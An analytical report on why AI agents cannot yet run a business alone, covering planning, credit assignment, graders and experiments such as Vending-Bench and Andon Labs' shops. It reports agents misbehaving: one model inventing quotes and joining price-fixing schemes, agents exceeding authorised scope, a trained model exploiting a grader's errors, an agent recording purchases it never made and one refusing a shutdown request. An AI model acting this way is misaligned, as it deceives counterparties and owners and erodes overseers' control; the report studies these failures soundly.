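We also can't tell from this record whether the abilities came from more compute or from years of research, because the two grew together. If they came mostly from research, a slowdown in compute wouldn't matter much. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) suggests that compute matters more, because most important software innovations seem to take a lot of compute to discover and to work only in large models.

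The billion-dollar company clearly needs the first two missing abilities. If it sells software, it could probably manage without the third.

### Why reasoning looked easy

Patel objected that recent abilities had required little extra compute. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and reasoning seemed to have needed a similarly small increase. He asked why agency should be any different.

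Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only because years of other work came first. Anyone who tried to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and tens of trillions of tokens of text to give the model enough knowledge to reason with. They would also have needed to make the model fast enough to practise on long answers. He thought agency might also look fairly simple in three to five years, after a lot of difficult work on everything it depends on.

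Patel replied that nobody in 2015 had a base to build on, whereas developers now have pretrained models and know how to apply RL to them. Erdil pointed out that AlphaZero had looked like a promising base too, but its approach didn't work very well when people applied it to mathematics.

Besiroglu is right about the history, but we can't tell from it how much of the work on agency remained in 2025. If pretraining and RL for reasoning were most of the work that agency requires, Patel's optimism was justified.

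Another reason Erdil expected agency to be harder than reasoning is that many AI milestones since 1950, such as chess, were already feats of reasoning. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers. Erdil's explanation is that evolution has had a long time to refine the skills nearly everyone shares. People differ enormously at chess, which suggests that evolution never optimised us for it. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude of progress in hardware and software to get from the level of a middling club player to that of the world champion.

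By that reasoning, an AI running a company may have less trouble with strategy, for which people's talent varies a lot, than with things almost anyone can do, such as noticing that a plan has stopped working.

### Barnett's reply that flaws get fixed

Matthew Barnett, the third founder of Mechanize, used the same count to argue for earlier dates. In a debate with Erdil for Epoch in early 2025, he reasoned that AI had mastered games, language and mathematics within about ten years. If only three or four such domains remained, AI might be 10 to 15 years from doing everything. Erdil replied that the first three had taken nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute, far more than was left, and Barnett conceded the point. Erdil expected AI to gain another major ability before 2030, but guessed that it would be something other than agency, such as handling long contexts.

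Barnett had more success arguing that weak agency is a flaw developers will patch. New models repeatedly did things that critics had said language models were too stupid to do. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating experts within about a year. He accepted that models would always be bad at something, but argued that people are too and still hold jobs.

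Erdil thought developers were fixing models' failures on individual puzzles without fixing what caused them. In one of his examples, an LLM has to find a password hidden in one of 16 numbered files. Opening a file costs $1, and the LLM is told that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random. In another version, a password worth $3 is in one of ten files. The sensible choice is not to look, but the models usually played and lost money.

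These puzzles take only a few steps, so the mistakes can't be explained by a loss of coherence over a long task. Erdil concluded that coherence and agency are separate gaps. He also cited the video game Pokémon Red, in which Claude could tell a stuck player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon but took about three days to get out itself. When something unexpected happened in a game, models often treated the game as broken instead of looking for their own mistake.

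All of these examples involve models from early 2025. Agents have since become much better at unfamiliar games and long programming tasks, which supports Barnett's view of those particular flaws. Erdil's case against counting "one or two things left" has held up better. Someone could have made the same count in 2010, and for years people treated common-sense questions about stacked objects as a decisive test. Models learned to answer them, and the economy hardly changed. New gaps tend to become visible only after older ones close, which is a reason to distrust low counts but not a basis for a better estimate.

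### A shortage of practice

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, published later in 2025, the three founders discuss why these abilities were missing (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They list poor reliability, poor performance on long contexts and overly narrow agentic skills. RL made models good at the tasks they practised but not at others, which they call "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They propose training models on records of professionals at work, then letting them practise in realistic simulated workplaces. The simulations available then were crude. Most didn't let a model work with more than two others, and a standard connection to the office chat program Slack couldn't search old messages.

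Producing data and training environments is ordinary engineering. So on this point, three people known for saying that several abilities are missing were not saying that an algorithm was missing. Erdil had already told Barnett he thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of data showing models making and following plans would be enough to turn the models of the time into competent agents. But nobody has that data, and he didn't know what it would cost to produce.

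A month later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) did predict new methods, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They estimated that DeepSeek's R1 had practised on about 600,000 mathematical problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes per problem. For RL to use as much compute as pretraining, they estimated, models would need around 10,000 years of such practice. The essay proposes "replication training", in which a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification and a program checks that the copy behaves like the original. Some of these jobs would take a person months, so the model would have to notice early mistakes and recover from them.

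The essay calls replication training the next paradigm, but probably not the last. A model trained this way might still be poor at management and at planning outside software. The founders therefore expected at least two new ways of training. However, replication training sounds more like a standard breakthrough, or even ordinary engineering, than a paradigm shift.

They have a financial interest in this diagnosis, because Mechanize sells RL environments to the leading AI companies. Patel is one of its investors. The diagnosis could still be right, but this is a reason to want evidence from people without a financial interest in it.

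Their forecasts have varied more than their arguments. In the debate with Barnett, Erdil put full automation of remote work 30 years away, but in his April 2025 essay he gave a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance within ten. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor*, most leading forecasters shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu was an exception.

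### Hassabis's "one or two"

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until he recently became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, gives a lower count. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He listed continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Later in the interview he added world models, which he thought essential for planning years ahead. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that he also named learning from just a few examples in the same month.

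Hassabis names six gaps but only one or two breakthroughs, so he must expect one advance to close several gaps, or ordinary engineering to close the rest. He left open whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough for all of them, though if pushed he would bet that it wouldn't. Unlike LeCun, he is sure that large general-purpose models such as LLMs will be a key part of AGI, and he is unsure only whether they will be all of it.

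Hassabis's AGI would also have to do far more than an agent that can run a company. It would have to invent a theory like general relativity, start a new genre of art and control a body as well as an athlete does. If one of his breakthroughs is for that kind of originality, an agent that runs a company might need fewer breakthroughs than he counts. But each one could be a paradigm shift. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of another interview, quotes him as calling them "transformer-level".

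His timeline for AGI has shortened quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Later in 2026 he told an interviewer that he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

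His list changed much less, at least until spring. In April 2026 he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning, along with consistency. Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress in agents. This would fit if he now thinks the gaps are easier to close, but an earlier date could also mean that he expects the breakthroughs sooner.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a sceptical forum post about his earlier forecasts, doubted that Hassabis knew everything that was missing. It proposed forecasting each research problem separately instead of AGI as a whole. This would at least show which breakthroughs a forecaster expects and when.

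### What the lists have in common

The table compares five lists of what AI still lacks. The Mechanize column combines the founders' interviews and essays from 2025, and the Hassabis column combines his statements from January and April 2026. LeCun's list comes from his talk at Davos, as Kahn reports it. Khoja and Hiscott's list includes gaps that they expect ordinary engineering to close.

| Gap | Mechanize founders | Hassabis | LeCun | Khoja and Hiscott | Cotra | Lists |
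|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, or coherence over long tasks | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 4 |
| Learning on the job | – | yes | – | yes | yes | 3 |
| Long-term planning or agency | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 3 |
| Reliability | yes | yes | – | yes | – | 3 |
| A world model, including how objects behave | – | yes | yes | yes | – | 3 |
| Full use of images and sound | yes | – | – | yes | – | 2 |
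| Learning from few examples | – | yes | – | – | – | 1 |

Memory appears most often on lists of missing capabilities, partly because the term is broad enough to cover both a longer context and a model that changes its weights. The lists also aren't independent, since the people who write them read and argue with one another. The repetition is decent evidence that the gaps are real, but weak evidence about how many advances would close them.

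A broader survey found similar doubts about scaling. A March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, drew on a survey of 475 people. About two thirds were academics, and just over half were in North America. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

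The survey didn't measure how many advances these people thought were missing, so the 76% may include some who would say one and others who would say ten. They answered before most of the progress in agents described above. They may also have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included RL on long tasks, which was still new.

### Planning in large steps

Several of these lists include planning. For a job that lasts a year, an agent has to plan hierarchically:

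1. Choose a few large steps, such as finding a supplier, testing the product on 50 customers and then hiring sales staff.
2. Estimate what each will cost and whether it can work, without knowing the details.
3. Work out the details only for the step that comes next.
4. Change the larger plan when a result undermines it. If the test customers dislike the product, the agent shouldn't go on to hire the sales staff.

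Planning in stages greatly reduces the number of plans an agent has to compare. If an agent has ten options at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion possible plans. Suppose it instead divides the job into three stages of four steps and has ten options for what each stage should achieve. It then compares 1,000 outlines, plus 10,000 detailed plans for each of the three stages, or 31,000 in all. But this works only if the agent can judge an outline before filling it in, and if the stages don't interfere with one another much.

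An LLM can easily write an outline of this kind, but judging it is harder. The model's estimate of how long it takes to find a supplier comes from what people have written about other companies, so it may be badly wrong for this one. Because the model writes the steps one after another, it can also easily continue with a plan whose first assumption was false. A reasoning model can drop a bad idea before it acts, but it can't undo an action such as signing a contract.

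The written plan is also only text in the model's context, so after a few hundred actions the model may follow the latest e-mail instead. Claude had similar trouble in Mount Moon, where it knew the route but didn't act on it. The agent also has to decide when to revise the plan, because it may never finish anything if it revises after every setback, and it can spend months on a product nobody wants if it hardly ever revises.

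Developers have made progress by separating planning from execution. In Plan-and-Act, which Lutfi Eren Erdogan and colleagues published in 2025, one model writes a plan for a task on a website and another carries it out. The system completed about 58% of the tasks in a benchmark that simulates websites, and rewriting the plan after each action accounted for roughly ten of those percentage points. Those tasks are short, though, and their goals are clear from the start.

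Software provides better evidence that planning may not need a separate breakthrough. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year agents would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An agent could hardly finish such a task without dividing it into parts, so it must have learned some planning from ordinary training. But software tests make poor planning less harmful, because they expose a bad decision before the agent builds much on it.

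### One reward for 10,000 steps

An agent could learn to plan better from the results of its plans, but it would have to work out which decisions caused them. This is credit assignment. In the simplest kind of RL, a training program changes the model's weights in the direction

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the reward for the whole run, b is the average reward over many runs, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t. The sum covers every step, with the same factor R − b for each. If a run of 10,000 steps succeeds, the program therefore reinforces the worst mistake and thousands of irrelevant actions with the same weight as the best decision.

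The blunders do cancel out eventually, but it can take a great many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and choosing a better supplier would raise its chances to 51%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level would require about 39,000 runs with each supplier.

Longer tasks also provide fewer rewards for the same amount of practice. R1's six years of mathematics practice contained 600,000 problems, each with a checkable answer. If every task took a year, the 10,000 years of practice that the Mechanize founders call for would provide only 10,000 rewards.

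The calculation about suppliers is somewhat too pessimistic, because a model can learn from what different tasks have in common. A habit such as testing a program before submitting it helps in thousands of different runs, so its benefit shows up much sooner. This is probably why RL works as well as it does on tasks of moderate length. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an open model on attempts with many rounds of action and feedback, which raised its success rate from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model can learn much less from other tasks about a choice of supplier that matters to only one company.

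One remedy is a process reward, a grade for each step or group of steps. This gives the training program thousands of signals per run instead of one. But the grader has to judge whether a step was good before its result is known. DeepSeek tried process rewards when it trained R1 and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. Using a model as the judge also encouraged the trained model to exploit the judge's errors.

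Another remedy is to train a second model to estimate the chance of eventual success from any situation. If V(s) is that estimate, the credit for step t is

Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the company's chance of success is 40% before it signs with a supplier and 34% afterwards, the signing gets a credit of −0.06. With V set to 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, the credits for a whole run add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so the method divides that difference among the steps that caused it. Under careless process rewards, an agent that earns points for every useful-looking action can collect them forever by going in circles. With these credits, it loses whatever it gained when the estimate falls back to where it started.

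To estimate V well, the second model needs many finished runs from similar situations. In Go, a program can get these by playing millions of games, but a company that sells an unusual product in a new market has few precedents. If the estimates are wrong, the agent learns the wrong lessons.

GiGPO, a 2025 method from Lang Feng and colleagues, avoids the second model. It finds points where different runs reached the same situation and compares the outcomes of the actions taken there. A standard method gives every step in a run the same credit, and GiGPO beat it by more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on simulated shopping. Comparing actions this way is easy in simulations, because many runs pass through the same kitchen. An agent running a company goes through March only once, so it never finds out what would have happened if it had raised prices then.

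### Work that no program can mark

All of these methods depend on someone being able to score at least the final result. For much of a company's work, it's hard to say what a good result is. Erdil and colleagues contrast checking that new code passes its tests with judging whether an agent understood a customer with only a rough idea of what they wanted. It is just as hard to reward an agent for avoiding "trapdoor decisions", choices that are difficult to undo. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

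The usual substitute for an automatic test is a grader, a model that reads the agent's work and scores it. Developers can train one on people's choices between pairs of answers or simply ask an LLM for a mark out of ten. To make the marks less arbitrary, they can give it a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

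R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for a plan to enter a new market might give three points for a realistic estimate of costs, two for naming the main competitors and one for explaining how to withdraw if sales are poor.

Rubrics do help in fields where experts broadly agree on what a good answer contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, published in 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used them to train a model to answer medical questions. The model scored more than 25% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a grader's single overall mark. A doctor can list in advance most of what a patient needs to hear, but an owner who could list most of what a new business needs would already have a good part of its strategy. An agent could also meet every criterion above with a plan that loses money.

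Training against an imperfect grader also rewards its mistakes. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, both following a bell curve. If developers keep the attempts with the highest scores, the real share of the improvement is on average

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the spread in quality and σ_e is the spread in the errors. If the two are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. RL can do worse than this, because the model learns which mistakes the grader makes and produces more of whatever triggers them.

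In an extreme case that Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in 2025, several LLM graders often marked an answer as correct when it contained only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". They noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. They fixed it by training a grader on these empty answers, but that protects only against tricks somebody has already found.

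People still catch many errors that a grader misses. An Epoch researcher gave the best agents of 2026 three tasks from the institute's own work, chosen to require long planning, creativity and taste. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the results looked fine but weren't usable. A grader that judged only the surface would have rewarded them. Expert reviewers would be better, but paying them to mark millions of attempts would be far too expensive.

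The owner of a company could reward the agent for profit instead of using graders. Profit is harder to fake than a good report, though fraud can still produce it for a while. But profit arrives months after the decisions that led to it, so the agent again gets one reward for thousands of steps.

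## What agents have done when left alone

Several experiments since 2025 have judged agents by the profit they make. Profit may come too late to train an agent well, but it is a reasonable way to judge a finished one. Most of the experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives agents small businesses to run, such as a vending machine or a shop. The goals are still broader than those in most METR tasks.

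### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices, keep the machine stocked and pay daily fees. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries never arrive, and customers ask for refunds. Nobody helps during the run. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

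A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed. That is far more than a model's context can hold, so the harness has to condense the record repeatedly.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the public ranking with an average of $11,182, or 22 times its starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so the best agent's result would be about 18% of that. An agent that can trade for a year and make this much has a fair amount of coherence, and mostly lacks the skill to make more.

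Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of why Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

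These seemingly unrelated weaknesses may share a cause. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its context filled up sooner and the harness condensed the record more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent lost some of its memory each time, which would mean that the extra reasoning made it forget more.

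But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 on the High setting used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did on Max and still earned less.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried this with real snacks, in an experiment called Project Vend. They put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its first instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius lost money in that first phase, in 2025, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

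The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models, better tools and new instructions largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Claudius had a lot of help from people, who stacked the shelves, delivered the goods and got it out of awkward deals with customers. It also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

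People also kept redesigning the system while it ran. One of the most useful changes forced Claudius to research prices and delivery times before promising them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. An agent running a company unsupervised would have to discover the need for such a rule from its own losses.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash also tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is a problem for any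 harness that relies on one copy of a model to check another.

Claudius was also easy to fool. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. Anthropic suspects many of these problems arise because models are trained to be helpful and so do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

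Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 10 April 2026, is closer to the billion-dollar company. Its founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They then gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, found painters and contractors, and interviewed and hired the staff, although Andon Labs is formally their employer.

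A San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna lost $13,000 in roughly its first two weeks, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

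The loss itself is weak evidence, because new shops often lose money and two weeks is a short time. The founders also chose a location where a year's rent is $90,000, nearly all of Luna's starting money, and they left out price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna what things cost. A human manager might have lost money under those conditions too. The mistakes with stock and schedules are more informative, because a competent manager would have avoided them whatever the rent. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, thought Luna could do each task individually but might lack something more strategic.

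By June his co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more confident. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could run the vending machine much better than the agent did. By then agents were also running a café in Sweden, and it passed a labour inspection. These are a founder's claims about his own company's work, and he gave no profit figures. He also said that agents do better at simpler operations, and that the shop and the café were messier than the vending machine.

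A test with about 25 Fortune journalists supports that last point. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for conference attendees, and the journalists bombarded it with requests. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies barely arrived in time. Petersson said it was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Much of running a company is handling many tasks at once.

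### Research without a set answer

Research is also a broad goal, and an agent can do much of it without people to handle physical tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

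Two cases are a very small sample, and the authors might have been hard on a rival version of their own work. But the agents probably had trouble deciding which experiments to run or judging what the results were worth, since the engineering evidently didn't stop them. METR's agents seem to have had similar trouble in the NanoGPT speedrun, where they ran short of good ideas.

AI companies report more success, but on work with more supervision. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Many of these tasks might therefore have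 failed if people had left the agents alone.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though people still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures how much of the work Claude directs, which can include projects where a person watches for mistakes. No index yet measures how often those projects would have succeeded without supervision.

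### Clients and test suites

Freelance projects are broader than a programming task but narrower than running a company. The client describes what they want and supplies some files, and the freelancer works out the rest. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, gave agents 240 of these projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

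That score is too old to be a good measure of the agents of late 2026, but the reasons for the failures have probably changed less. The most common was poor quality, followed by incomplete work, and some agents delivered files that wouldn't open. An agent could have caught the broken files with a simple check, but it needs some taste to see that a logo looks amateurish. Poor quality also spoiled the work that agents did for the Epoch researcher in 2026.

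A large software port gives an agent much better conditions. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and porting it to the programming language Rust is a far larger job than any described above. But the agent can run the old program to see what the new one should do with almost any input, and a test can expose a mistake within minutes. Nobody has to decide what Bun should be for or whether its users would prefer something else.

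Luna's job was far smaller, but it couldn't run a test to find out that a shop needed fewer candles. The length of a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it alone.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

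Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing context. The 62.7% is from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, so it is the fair figure to compare with earlier models' scores. Since the model was the same, the 37-point difference comes from the software around it. Some of the apparent failure to learn the games must therefore be a failure to retain what the model has already learned.

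The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence against the view that LLM agents can only handle situations they have trained on. It is also relevant to broad goals, because the agent has to infer an aim that nobody has stated. But each game has a definite aim chosen by its designers, and an agent that works out the aim can tell when it has won. The instruction to build a profitable company leaves much more for the agent to decide, and a bad first guess about what customers want may use up most of the money.

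### Three tests from 2025

In their 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil discussed three achievements that might show that their long timelines were wrong. Two can be compared fairly directly with what had happened by late 2026.

The first was booking a flight. Erdil said that the agents of April 2025 couldn't do this properly, but he expected that agents could by the end of that year. He didn't regard it as a test of his view, because booking flights is only a small part of a travel agent's job, and he thought the hard part of a job was combining such tasks. Current agents can probably book a flight, since Luna and Vendo could both order goods online. Luna's trouble with the shop fits Erdil's argument, since it could do most of the individual tasks.

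Besiroglu proposed a harder test, in which an agent would download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online game store, and play it to the end. The game would have come out after the model's training, so the model couldn't remember any tutorials for it. ARC-AGI-3 is the closest match, because its games are also unfamiliar. But a commercial game can last dozens of hours and require the agent to follow moving images and a long story. Astra's score makes it much more plausible that an agent could pass Besiroglu's test, but doesn't prove that one would.

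Besiroglu's last test was revenue. He told Patel that he would change his mind if OpenAI made something like $500 billion. He gave it perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion, and said that reaching it wouldn't change his view a great deal. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, about a seventh of Besiroglu's figure. Adding Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Reuters put at over $65 billion at the end of July, brings the total to little more than a quarter of it.

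Revenue is also an odd measure of autonomy. A company could earn $500 billion from closely supervised agents if they saved their supervisors enough time. It could also earn very little at first from an agent that is safe to leave alone for a year, because few owners would trust it.

### Sorting the failures

It would help to know which missing ability causes most of the failures. The table sorts some of the failures by apparent cause and gives another explanation for each that fits about as well.

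| What happened | Apparent cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Luna put the staff's toilet seat covers on sale | Memory | A stock list that didn't separate supplies from goods |
| Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made | Memory | Poor planning under a flood of requests |
| Opus 4.8 left its vending machine mostly empty | Planning | Loss of its notes about stock |
| Luna's staff schedule closed the shop | Planning | Loss of earlier arrangements with staff |
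| Authors rejected the agents' research | Judgement of quality | A poor choice of experiments |
| Luna's shop had misprinted mugs and T-shirts | Perception | No step for checking deliveries |
| Claudius and Cash exchanged mystical messages all night | Drift from the goal | A habit from training that two copies reinforced |
| Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote | None of these | Training to be agreeable |

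The sorting is not very reliable, because the evidence for most of these failures is a short description by someone who saw the result. An empty vending machine looks the same whether the agent forgot the stock level or never planned to reorder. Agents can also explain their mistakes, but explanations they write afterwards may have little to do with the causes.

Two of the comparisons are better evidence because researchers changed the conditions and compared the scores. They ran Opus 4.8 at two levels of effort and Astra in two harnesses. Both comparisons suggest that losing track of earlier information hurts performance a lot, but they don't show that memory is the largest cause of failure. Researchers can change how a harness handles context in an afternoon, but they have no setting that improves an agent's judgement. So there is more evidence for memory partly because it is the easiest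 cause to test.

Researchers could use the same method more widely by saving the state of a run shortly before a failure and restarting it many times with one kind of help. If an agent with a complete and accurate record of its stock still lets the machine run empty, memory isn't the problem. If it succeeds when given a plan, the problem is probably planning. With enough restarts, researchers could estimate what share of the failures each kind of help prevents. The shares could add up to more than 100%, since a good record and a good plan might each prevent the same mistake.

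Of the five causes, perception has the weakest support in these reports. The shop and the café need people partly because Luna has no hands, and Petersson joked that nobody had found a way for software to control a coffee maker. That is a lack of equipment rather than of perception, and it would hardly affect a software company.

Some of the most expensive mistakes came from agents being too trusting, which fits none of the five causes and isn't on the lists of missing abilities that Hassabis, LeCun and others have drawn up. Developers may be able to train it away. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, whereas Claudius had believed much cruder stories. But the improvement isn't steady, since Opus 4.8 lost far more to swindlers than the model before it. People who deal with a company's agent will also have a year to find out how to deceive it.

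### Staying within what the owner allows

In 2026 some agents also did things they weren't authorised to do. OpenAI shelved the planned release of one model partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The business simulations contain milder examples. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can send one another messages and money. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a July 2026 round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors in negotiations with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point it recognised that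 fixing prices could violate American competition law, but it later moved toward similar schemes.

It's unclear how much this shows about real businesses. The only score was the bank balance, and models often recognise that they are in a simulation. An agent that cheats in a simulation may be honest when running a real shop, but an owner can't rely on that, because the agent might mistake the real shop for a simulation.

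One view is that keeping agents within scope needs no new method. Developers can penalise violations in training, and Opus 4.8 is evidence that models can improve. Andon Labs found that it fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and never saw it lie about refunds, as some of those models had. A harness can also make some violations impossible. Claudius, for example, couldn't pay for anything by itself.

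Twelve days later, however, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the newer Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. And when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, its reasoning seemed to be about the risk of punishment, not ethics. That may be good enough while someone is watching, but this report is about agents that are left alone.

Restricting the harness also works less well for a broad goal. An agent running a vending machine can manage without a bank account, but one running a company has to spend money, sign contracts and write to strangers. Software permissions can't allow honest contracts while blocking fraudulent ones. The owner also can't list every forbidden action in advance, so the agent has to work out many of the limits from a general idea of what the owner would accept.

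The required reliability is very high because some violations can't be undone. If an agent takes n consequential actions in a year and each has a small, independent chance p of being a serious violation, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent takes 10,000 such actions and commits a violation in one of every 10,000 on average, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. For that chance to fall to 1%, the violation rate has to fall to about one in a million. To be 95% confident that an agent had reached that rate, testers would have to see about 3 million consequential actions without a violation, which is 300 years of such a company's work. They could run that many in simulations, but the results would hold only if the agent behaves the same way there as it does in a real company.

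More capable agents won't necessarily be better at staying within scope. Opus 5 earned more than Opus 4.8 but behaved worse, and better planning or memory could help an agent get around a rule. It is unclear whether keeping agents within scope requires a breakthrough. If violations are mostly careless mistakes, they should become rarer as agents become more reliable. But if they come from training that rewards results, more of it could make violations more frequent or harder to detect, and developers would need a new way to train agents or verify what they do.

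An owner also needs to be able to take control back. Lichtenberg reports that during the Fortune test, a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand over to a human, and it refused. That may have been correct, since the journalist was a customer and the same caution protected Vendo from the forged letter. But if the real owner sent the same request, the agent would have to recognise that it came from the owner and obey.

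## Whether one advance would close several gaps

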